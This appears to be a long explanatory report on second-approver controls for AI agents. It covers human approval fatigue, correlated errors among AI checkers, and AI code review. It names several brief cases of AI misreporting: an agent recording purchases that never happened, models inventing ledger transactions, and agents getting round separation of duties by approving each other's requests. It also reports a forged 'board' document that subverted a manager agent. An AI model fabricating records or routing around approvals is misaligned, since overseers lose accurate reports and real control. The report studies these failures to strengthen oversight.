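Hospitals have used second checks on medicines for decades. Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2021). A reviewer who did not know which doses a second nurse had checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

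The hospital required a second check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses completed a double-check on 93.5 per cent of these. But for 92.5 per cent of the 3,563 doses, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second, which researchers call a primed check. Only 36 doses (1.0 per cent) received an independent check. Among the doses that required it, double-checking made no clear difference to errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95 per cent interval 0.65 to 1.21).

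Nurses could choose whether to double-check the other 1,577 doses and did so for 416. The odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for the double-checked doses. People may pay more attention to a check that someone has specifically asked for, as Swain and Guttmann assumed for one-off checks. Careful nurses may also ask for more checks, which would produce the same pattern even if the checks prevented no errors.

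The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking works. Earlier research is also inconclusive. Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and one measured only whether staff followed the rule. The study that found no significant link was a simulation in which 33 per cent of nurses in the double-checking group noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9 per cent in the single-checking group. It is weak evidence either way because it had only 43 pairs of nurses and the two groups handled different drugs.

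The Institute for Safe Medication Practices responded to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, arguing that hospitals should keep independent checks but use them judiciously. That advice fits the evidence reasonably well. Routine, primed checks have the poorest record, and they most resemble an approver reading an agent's proposal and clicking "approve".

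### Two officials and one bribe

Organisations also use a second approver to prevent corruption. Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this with 192 participants in Munich. A briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could keep the money and do nothing, or pay four units to do the briber a favour. The favour gave the briber 16 units and cost the public 24, which came out of payments to other participants or a donation to charity. The same people played together for ten rounds.

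In half the versions, two officials decided jointly. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for one minute. If they still disagreed, the honest choice stood, so either official could veto a dishonest one.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25 per cent of the time when one official decided. With two officials, the rate rose to 42 per cent when they split the bribe and 47 per cent when each received the full amount. If two officials had each independently gone along with a quarter of the deals, both would have agreed to only about 6 per cent. Schickora concluded from the officials' choices and messages that pairs decided mainly for profit, which crowded out concern for others. Pairs also seemed better at working out that returning favours would keep the bribes coming.

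In *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015) likewise found more corruption among groups than individuals in China and Germany. When other experimenters required two people to make the briber's decisions, the requirement made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

In Schickora's game, the two officials could discuss the bribe anonymously, neither risked being caught, and both made money from it. In an office, a colleague may report a proposal to steal, and an approver may gain nothing from a false payment. The results therefore do not show that second signatures generally increase fraud. But they are a good reason not to choose a second approver who profits from the deal, such as a manager whose bonus depends on it.

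### People approving agents' actions

An agent does not normally offer its approver a share of the money, so the main concern is whether the approver notices a bad action. The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

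The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the automated check would stop safe ones. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had little to lose, and Anthropic used the results to justify making the automated check the default in its product. Even if people refused dangerous commands three times as often when working with their own files, they would still miss more than half.

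The testers and the automated check also tended to miss the same commands. The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of them. On these commands the testers' miss rate rose from 86 to 95 per cent, which corresponds to an *a* of about 0.6, slightly above Swain and Guttmann's high dependence. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise, which is enough to create dependence even though the testers were not deferring to the automated check. The estimate is rough because it rests on only six catches.

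*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from showing people more information. Eighty volunteers made 960 approval decisions, using one of four screens. In one scenario, a user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals from some invoices. The agent then asked to send the auditor a file it had built from the raw invoice rows. The recipient and the file name both looked fine, so an approver could spot the problem only by knowing the original instruction and where the file's contents came from.

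| What the approver saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to a statement of the action's effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

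Most of the improvement came from giving approvers more information. The last two screens contained the same facts, and the difference between them in unsafe approvals could be due to chance. Linking the steps did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where approvers let through seven of 30 on each screen.

Half of the actions in this study were unsafe, a far higher share than an approver would see at work. The factory studies suggest that people find fewer faults when faults are rare, so these catch rates are probably higher than approvers would achieve in everyday work. This may partly explain why Anthropic's testers, who each saw one dangerous command in a whole coding session, did so much worse.

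*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested whether people block more overreach (action beyond what the user wanted) by writing rules for their agent in advance than by answering prompts about actions as they come up. In an initial sample of 94 people, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the prompts. People who relied on prompts approved 40.3 per cent of the overreaching actions they saw. People who had written rules approved 66.8 per cent of the overreaching actions that their rules referred back to them, though the two groups did not see the same mix of actions.

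### Fatigue and trust in the machine

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many prompts. In Anthropic's test, testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without enough scrutiny. It resembles the expectation that Swain and Guttmann described, and it can affect people who aren't tired. Anthropic's testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so fatigue during the session explains only a small part of their failure. Some may have arrived with a habit of clicking through prompts. But a firm that only gave its approvers more breaks would probably still have poor approvals.

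In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most of the commands are probably safe and a perfect approver would accept them too. Stronger evidence is that many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62 per cent had at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

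*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a short setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

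Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argues in The Register's *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* that people, like AI systems, are inconsistent and make things up. He says companies are comfortable with people mainly because they know how people fail. "So human-in-the-loop isn't necessarily the gold standard," he said. Google, Microsoft and IBM take a similar view, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. All four companies sell AI systems, and customers will buy more of them if a person does not have to approve every step.

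Inconsistency is the weaker part of his case. An inconsistent checker who misses one error in five at random still removes 80 per cent of the errors, as the simple multiplication assumes. Loss of attention is more serious because it can bring the catch rate close to zero while the records still show a named person approving every action.

### Checking before seeing the agent's answer

The most direct way to reduce dependence is to withhold the agent's answer until the reviewer has reached their own. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends this approach for medicines. The second nurse checks the dose against the original order and the prepared medicine before looking at the first nurse's check.

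For the £4,800 pump, the approver would open the order, the delivery note and the vendor file, then type in the amount and the last digits of the supplier's bank account. The software would hide the agent's proposal until then, so that the approver couldn't simply agree with it. It would stop the payment if the approver's entries differed from the proposal.

In the worked example, moving from high dependence to none would cut the share of items that remain wrong from 5.25 to 0.5 per cent. Adding another reviewer while dependence stays high would cut it only to about 2.8 per cent. One person who works from the source documents may therefore catch more errors than two who read the agent's proposal.

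Blind checking will not expose a forged invoice if the reviewer relies on the same forgery. It is also impractical when the reviewer would have to repeat days of work, as with a large change to a program. In that case, the reviewer can write down what the finished program must do, and choose some tests, before reading the agent's report. Neither Anthropic nor Hossain and colleagues tested blind checking, so its benefit for approving agents' actions is inferred from the formulas and from hospital practice.

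### Fewer approvals, kept for risky actions

Many systems could ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that safety peaks when only some actions are sent to the reviewer. Sending more reduces safety because the attention lost outweighs the benefit of the extra reviews. This result comes from a model with assumed fatigue rates, not from a study of people.

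Anthropic's catch rates give a rough sense of the effect's size. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions in a session, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them. If the approver catches 17 per cent of the dangerous actions in the first 50 and 5 per cent after that, the overall rate is 8 per cent. Now suppose software selects the 20 riskiest actions for review, and these include nine-tenths of the dangerous ones. The approver, still fresh, catches 17 per cent of the dangerous actions selected, or about 15 per cent of all the dangerous actions in the session.

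That nearly doubles the catch rate, but 85 per cent of the dangerous actions still get through. Fewer prompts therefore have to be combined with better information for the approver and limits on what the agent can do at all. The selection also means that the remaining tenth of the dangerous actions no longer reaches a person.

Which actions get checked usually depends on whether they can be undone and how far their effects would spread. Anthropic's automated check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. An organisation can let the agent edit a draft without asking, have software check a routine payment to a known supplier, and require human review for a new supplier, a large amount or a deletion.

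People also seem to engage more with some requests than others. Claude Code's users reject 3 per cent of permission prompts but 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Users probably reject many plans out of preference rather than because they found an error, but the higher rate still suggests that they read them. Human review may therefore be more useful on a plan than on the fortieth permission prompt. The approver would still need later checks, since agents do not always follow the plan.

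Asking a person to check only at the end is a poor substitute for checks along the way. In interviews and trials for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people who found a mistake in finished work had to review the agent's history from the beginning, diagnose the fault, correct it and redo what followed. The best interval between checks depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how much work an undetected one would spoil.

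### Planting errors to measure attention

An organisation can measure its approvers' miss rate by occasionally giving them a proposal that it knows to be wrong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this to test whether approval has become a habit, with the software blocking the planted action before it takes effect. If approvers sign whatever they see, the agent in practice has more autonomy than the firm's policy allows.

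Suppose a firm plants 60 wrong payments over a few months and its approvers stop 45. The estimated miss rate is 25 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If the firm planted only ten, the margin would be too wide to tell a good reviewer from a poor one.

The planted errors should be of several kinds and as hard to spot as real ones. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted hazards, staff identified or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards, but only 55 per cent noticed the wrong drug and 63 per cent noticed an expired one. A single average would have hidden these differences. Planting errors may also make approvers more attentive, because faults become less rare and approvers have a reason to expect one. If so, the measured rate applies only while the planting continues.

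*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also suggests recording how long approvers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. These records are easy to collect but harder to interpret. A two-second approval of a complicated payment is strong evidence that nobody read it, but a slow approval may only mean that the approver was busy with something else.

### Reviewer hours for 1,000 actions a day

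Total review time is the number of actions multiplied by the time each one takes. The table uses the decision times from Hossain and colleagues and the average of 6.4 minutes that Westbrook and colleagues recorded for a hospital double-check. The hospital figure is only a stand-in for the time needed to check a payment carefully against its documents.

| Arrangement | Time per action | Reviewer hours a day |
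|---|---|---|
| A short description of all 1,000 actions | 16.3 seconds | 4.5 |
| Linked evidence for all 1,000 | 33.2 seconds | 9.2 |
| A full log for all 1,000 | 38.6 seconds | 10.7 |
| A careful check of all 1,000 | 6.4 minutes | 107 |
| A careful check of the 50 riskiest | 6.4 minutes | 5.3 |

Checking everything carefully would take 18 people if each can review attentively for six hours a day. The quicker arrangements need only one or two people, but their false alarms create more work. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 actions are wrong. At the rates Hossain and colleagues measured, approvers with linked evidence would let through about five of the 20 and refuse about 139 of the 980 sound ones. Rechecking those 139 at 6.4 minutes each would take another 15 hours. Approvers who see fewer unsafe actions would presumably refuse less often, raising fewer false alarms but letting more of the wrong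 actions through.

Carefully checking the 50 riskiest actions takes less than an hour longer than quickly approving all 1,000. A firm that switches must still cover the other 950 by restricting what the agent can do without approval and checking a random sample afterwards.

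## A second AI agent as the checker

Carefully checking 1,000 actions a day would take about 18 people, so a firm may prefer to give the job to another AI agent. An AI checker can read every action alongside the full log, and it does not get tired. The protection it gives depends on what the two agents have in common.

| Checker | Training | Context | Instructions | Configurer and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
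| The same agent, in the same session | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| The same model, in a fresh session | Same | Separate, unless someone passes on the first agent's notes | Often the same request | Usually the same configurer, sometimes the same credentials |
| A different model | Different, though developers use overlapping data and methods | Separate, with the same exception | Often the same request | Usually the same configurer, sometimes the same credentials |
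| A fixed program, such as a test suite | None | None | Rules that somebody wrote in advance | Often the same configurer, and the agent may be able to edit the rules |

Each shared item lets through a different kind of failure. An agent that misread the request will still misread it when it reviews its own work in the same session. Two copies of one model have the same gaps in knowledge, even in separate sessions. If whoever configured both agents typed an approval limit of £50,000 instead of £5,000, both will apply the wrong limit, whatever models they use. And if both log in with the same credentials, an intruder who steals them can act as both maker and checker.

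### The same model in a fresh session

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviews by the same agent, by fresh sessions of the same model and by different models. The reviewers checked 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code and tutorials, each with five planted errors. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors a reviewer found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error.

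Reviews scored 27.1 per cent in the original session and 28.6 per cent in a fresh session, a difference that could be due to chance. The fresh reviewer also did not see the original request, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a clean context. But it gives little reason to think opening a new session is enough.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did not score clearly better than a fresh session of Claude either, but it found partly different errors. One review by GPT-5.4 and one by Claude together found 56.7 per cent of the planted errors, compared with 42.7 per cent for two fresh sessions of Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not clearly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from a third developer, scored below even Claude's review of its own work.

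In the experiment, the same agent session ran the Claude reviews and wrote up their results, and it kept no raw output. In one run, 92 per cent of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files. Song excluded that run because there was no way to verify that the reviewer had produced those findings.

A fresh session also helps only if the checker is given no hints about the verdict. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a checking agent inspected a set of folders and confirmed that another agent had moved all 21 files as asked. Given a biasing cue, the checker confirmed the same fact but marked the requirement as unmet and scored the work at 45 per cent. A confident summary from the first agent could presumably bias the checker in the work's favour.

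### How often different models make the same mistake

A checker from another developer would be valuable if its mistakes were unrelated to the first agent's. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models and more answer choices, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for guessing.

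Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. This makes a model a poor checker of other models' answers, because it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. For example, two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions even if their errors are unrelated.

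Both studies tested models that are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better.

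The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli's nine judges had an *r* of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of extra judges would bring the panel above 2.6.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) applied this formula to more recent models. Each judge picked the better of two answers, and the table covers the 400 pairs that every group judged. Open-weight models are models that their developers publish for anyone to run.

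| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation *r* | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six large models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The six large and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

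For two judges that err equally often, *r* can replace *a* in the dependence formula for human checkers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each get about 8 per cent of the pairs wrong. If one of them checks another, its miss rate *m* is about 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.08, or 60 per cent. That is slightly worse than the miss rate under the high dependence that Swain and Guttmann assumed between successive human checkers. The figure is only a rough guide because these judges compared short answers, not an agent's work.

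Question difficulty explains little of this overlap. When Hossain, Yousefi and Lim adjusted for how hard each pair was for the small models, the correlation among the large models hardly changed. In Kohli's main test, difficulty explained only 6.8 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

It is less clear whether changing the developer helps. In the tests by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, large models from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among Gemini models. But *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops, measured a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Its panel was worth only about 2.6 independent judges but still did better than any of its members alone.

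A weaker model can sometimes give a better second opinion. The correlation between a large model's errors and a small model's was only 0.07. Based on the averages in the table, a small model would miss about 43 per cent of a large model's errors, while another large model would miss about half. The small model would also object to about a third of the large model's correct answers, creating many false alarms. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that panels could become more accurate and more varied when weaker models replaced one or two strong ones that duplicated each other.

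### Whether models favour their own work

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own writing above equally good writing by others. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) had four models score conversations in which agents handled customers' complaints. After adjusting for how generously each model scored overall, it found that all four favored their own model family most. The effect was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and much smaller for GPT-5.

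*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) used results from an earlier experiment and found that models favoured model-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right on 71 per cent of questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 67 per cent, although Llama was more accurate.

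A firm that chooses a different model as the checker only to avoid self-preference may gain less than it expects, since that model can still favour work that resembles its own. The firm should at least hide from the checker who did the work. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), labels that identify a text as the judge's own or another's can bias the judge in either direction.

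### AI review of code

Developers already use one AI agent to review another's code, so the effect of a second agent is easiest to measure there. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming-contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and to Codex running GPT-5.5. Each model wrote a draft, then either the same model or the other one reviewed it and returned a final program. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run code. A program counted as working if it passed hidden tests.

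| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved before review | After review | Faulty drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 of 33 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 of 33 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 of 10 | 13 |

Claude failed to fix seven of GPT-5.5's 33 faulty drafts, or about one in five, which is similar to the invoice checker's miss rate. GPT-5.5 also repaired most of its own faulty drafts, which is better than the research on shared errors suggests. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it broke more than four times as many programs as it fixed. The reviewer's ability relative to the writer's seems to matter more here than whether they are different models.

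The reviewer could do this damage because it rewrote the program and nobody checked the rewrite. It was doing the work as well as verifying it. A reviewer that may only accept or reject cannot break a working program, although it can still reject one. The firm would also have done about as well by giving the job to Claude without any review. Claude alone solved 106 problems at 23 cents each, while GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer solved 104 at 44 cents each.

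A newer test of accept-or-reject review had much worse results. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models review 1,090 wrong implementations of programming requests, each paired with a correct one by the same author. Seven of the models, including all four Claude models, accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong implementations. The other three, GPT-5.6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6 Astra, were stricter but rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct ones.

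To compare lenient and strict reviewers, the researchers took the share of wrong work each one rejected and subtracted the share of correct work it rejected. A perfect reviewer would score 1 and a coin toss 0. None of the ten models scored above 0.15. Telling a model to be stricter would therefore probably make it reject more work without making it much better at recognising faults. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) likewise describes models' systematic tendency to overcorrect when judging whether code meets its requirements.

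The difference between the two tests probably comes from what the reviewer could see. A contest problem states everything the program must do. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, wrong code could rest on an outdated assumption about the rest of the project, and the reviewer may not have received enough information to notice. Most office work is closer to BOBA, because the fact that makes a payment wrong is often in another file.

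### Fixed programs

A fixed program shares no training with the agent it checks, and persuasive explanations have no effect on it. In Jing's system, a 1,635-line program checks each proposed action against a file of 17 rules. Given the same action and rules, it makes the same decision whichever model proposed the action. A digest stored out of the agent's reach would reveal any change to the program or the rules.

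A program written by an agent can still contain the agent's mistakes, and running it again will not reveal them. The tests should therefore come from a person, or from an agent that has seen the request but not the first agent's work, and the first agent should have no permission to change them.

Even a well-written program checks only what its author thought of. It can confirm that a payment matches the order and goes to the account in the vendor file, but not that the pump was worth buying. The program's gaps are also the same every day, so an action that gets through once will get through again. An AI checker is less predictable but can notice a problem that nobody wrote a rule for. A firm can use both by having the program decide whatever has an exact answer and giving the rest to the AI checker.

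### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company and its partner Andon Labs tested an AI supervisor in a small real business. Claudius, an agent built on Claude, ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It lost money in the first phase, partly because staff talked it into discounts and free items. For the second phase, Anthropic upgraded the model, provided better tools and added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius. The manager set sales targets and announced that it had to approve every financial decision.

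After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But when Claudius asked permission to treat a customer leniently, the manager approved about eight requests for every one it refused. Much of the leniency moved from discounts to refunds and store credits, which the manager allowed. It tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and both cost the shop the whole sale.

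The shop began to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have been despite the manager, which had many of the same blind spots as Claudius. In one case, an employee proposed that the shop agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. The manager was enthusiastic, and both agents were ready to go ahead with a contract for 400 pounds until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The manager then cancelled the plan.

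Several simpler changes worked better. Anthropic told Claudius to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, which made its quotes higher and more realistic. The inventory system showed what each item had cost, so Claudius was less likely to sell at a loss. Claudius could also collect payment before ordering goods, but it still had no way to pay suppliers itself, so every purchase went through a human. Anthropic summed up the lesson as "bureaucracy matters". A separate agent for custom merchandise also did well, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear division of work between the two agents.

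The Wall Street Journal's newsroom then tested the same pair of agents. According to the newspaper's account, republished by To Vima, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5. The journalists also staged a "boardroom coup" with a forged, official-looking document in which the board suspended the manager's power to approve decisions. Claudius passed the message on, and after some discussion the manager accepted it. The forgery worked on both agents because the manager had no independent way to check what the board had decided.

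Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes shops and cafés where a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson said he doubted humans could do much better than the agent that now runs the vending machine. But when about 25 journalists sent orders to another Andon agent, it lost track of several and recorded items as bought when they were not. It then rushed to order everything the night before the event. Checking its records against the suppliers' confirmations would have exposed the false entries much sooner.

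Humans still make some decisions at Andon's San Francisco shop. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that the managing agent recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The shop was losing money in September 2026, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

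### Agents that approve one another

Advice to companies differs on how far to trust a second agent. COSO's 2026 guidance lists comparison across independent models as one useful method. Microsoft, as cited by Jing, recommends using several agents where rules require separation. Its example is a financial firm where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them.

KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) is more cautious. It warns that an agent may rationalise another agent's inaccurate output, or unknowingly rely on it because checking it is outside the agent's task. It adds that a single flaw in a shared model can affect every agent at once, and that shared accounts weaken the audit trail. It advises companies to ask whether their agents all use one model or several.

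The COSO and KPMG positions are compatible, because COSO's method requires independent models and KPMG describes how models fail to be independent. The measurements support KPMG's caution about agents that share a model. They also suggest that a company buying from two developers should still test whether the two models make different mistakes on its own work.

Agents can also get around separation by passing requests to one another. According to an industry analysis that Jing quotes, humans cannot approve their own requests, but "Agents can, by routing through each other." Suppose two agents may each propose payments but may approve only each other's proposals. To pay a supplier £4,800, the first agent asks the second to submit the proposal and then approves it. The label on the payment shows two names, which satisfies the rule that Nash and Poland proposed, but the first agent made both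 decisions.

This can happen without any agent having bad intentions. An agent whose own approval is blocked may look for another way to finish the job, and an obvious one is to ask a colleague to approve it. The record is then as misleading as if the agent had approved the work itself with a borrowed password.

To prevent this, the software must record which agent started each request and keep that name attached when agents hand work to each other. It can then reject an approval from the agent that started the request. A stricter rule treats all agents working from one person's instructions as a single party, so none of them can approve another's actions. Jing did not test collusion between agents, so the results for the four-role system do not show how well it would resist collusion.

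### What an AI check adds

A second AI agent offers little protection against fraud by the person who configures both agents, since that person can change both sets of instructions. If a firm counts the second agent as the second approver, that person can switch off the control alone. The firm should record the agent's check as an automated test and leave the second approver's name blank until a person has approved the action.

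An AI check is much more useful against honest mistakes. A checker that misses 60 per cent of them still catches four in ten, and it can review every action for a few pence or, at most, a few pounds. In Xiang and colleagues' test, Claude's review of GPT-5.5's drafts added about 25 cents and 74 seconds per problem.

An AI checker can also help a person choose which answers to review. Suppose an agent and a checker each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each get 80 wrong. If the checker misses 60 per cent of the agent's errors, the two share 48 errors and disagree on 64 questions. A careful person who settles those 64 disagreements removes 32 of the agent's 80 errors. At 6.4 minutes per question, this takes about seven hours, compared with 107 hours to check all 1,000.

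The other 48 errors stay in the work because both models agree on them. If their mistakes were independent, the models would share only about six errors, though they would disagree on about 147 questions. The firm therefore has reason to spend less time on items where the models agree, but it should still have people check a random sample of them.

A firm can also measure an AI checker's miss rate more easily than a person's, because it can test the checker on hundreds of known errors in an afternoon without fatigue or heightened alertness affecting the results. The best test cases are the first agent's past mistakes, mixed with a larger number of its correct actions. General accuracy is a poor guide to whether a checker will catch those mistakes, since three models that were right 92 per cent of the time still shared most of their errors. The firm should repeat the test whenever it changes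 either model, because an upgrade can make the checker more accurate overall but also more likely to miss the same errors as the first agent.

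## What control standards and laws require

Under current standards, an AI agent may perform some of the separated duties, such as preparing a payment or posting it to the ledger. It generally cannot count as the second person, because rules that require two approvers usually mean two humans. Most of these rules predate agents, so what an agent may do often depends on whether a rule refers to a person, an employee or a process.

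The texts also differ in legal force. The US Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires listed companies to report on their financial controls. MaRisk is a circular in which BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, explains what banking law expects of a bank's risk management. The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue that US federal agencies must use and other organisations may adopt. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) is guidance with no legal force of its own.

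| Text | Who must follow it | May an agent do part of the work? | May it be the second person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes–Oxley, section 404 | Companies listed in the US | Yes, if the company can show that its controls work | No general rule requires a second person |
| MaRisk | German banks, through the law it interprets | It has no general ban | No, where it requires different employees |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Users of certain biometric systems, from 2 December 2027 | Yes, the system proposes the identification | No, two natural persons must confirm it |
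| NIST's catalogue | US federal agencies | Yes, as a process acting for a person | No, where dual authorisation applies |
| COSO's guidance | Nobody | Yes, with controls that match the risk | It does not settle the question |

### Output as a claim that needs evidence

COSO released its guidance on 23 February 2026, according to KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026). COSO announced it as a practical roadmap for applying its 2013 framework. The framework's five components and 17 principles stay the same.

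Because generative AI can be wrong while sounding confident, COSO's guidance is that companies should treat the AI's output as a claim that needs evidence and match the amount of human checking to the risk. If the invoice agent reports that a pump arrived, someone or something has to check the delivery note. For decisions with serious business, legal or regulatory effects, COSO suggests separating the AI's assistance from the authoritative decision.

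COSO does not require a person to approve every item. In one example, a reconciliation agent posts a match to the ledger by itself if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and no policy exception applies. It sends every other item to a person, with enough context to judge it.

This agent both compares records and posts entries, so it has part of both the verifying and recording duties. An agent under pressure to make totals agree could misuse that combination, as the models in AccountingBench did when they invented transactions. COSO's remedies include periodically redoing reconciliations by hand and tracking errors and reversals. These are compensating controls, and they may find a false entry only after it has reached the ledger.

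In another of COSO's cases, a system used past invoice patterns to record expected expenses. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the system failed to record the monthly expense. The accounting team caught the omission while investigating unusual differences at the end of the month. The team then added alerts for changed billing patterns and had a controller review the system's logic during each month-end close.

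### Settings and approvals

COSO recommends that people who can configure an AI system not have the authority to approve or review its outputs. The configuration includes the agent's instructions, its data sources and the thresholds for when it may act alone. COSO also wants companies to keep a version history of these settings and require approval for changes.

Changing a threshold requires this care because one change can remove hundreds of reviews. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 invoices a month. At a 95 per cent confidence threshold, it posts 1,600 automatically and sends 400 to a reviewer. If the configurer lowers the threshold to 80 per cent, the agent might post 1,900 and send only 100. The change would remove human review from 300 invoices a month without anyone having looked at those invoices.

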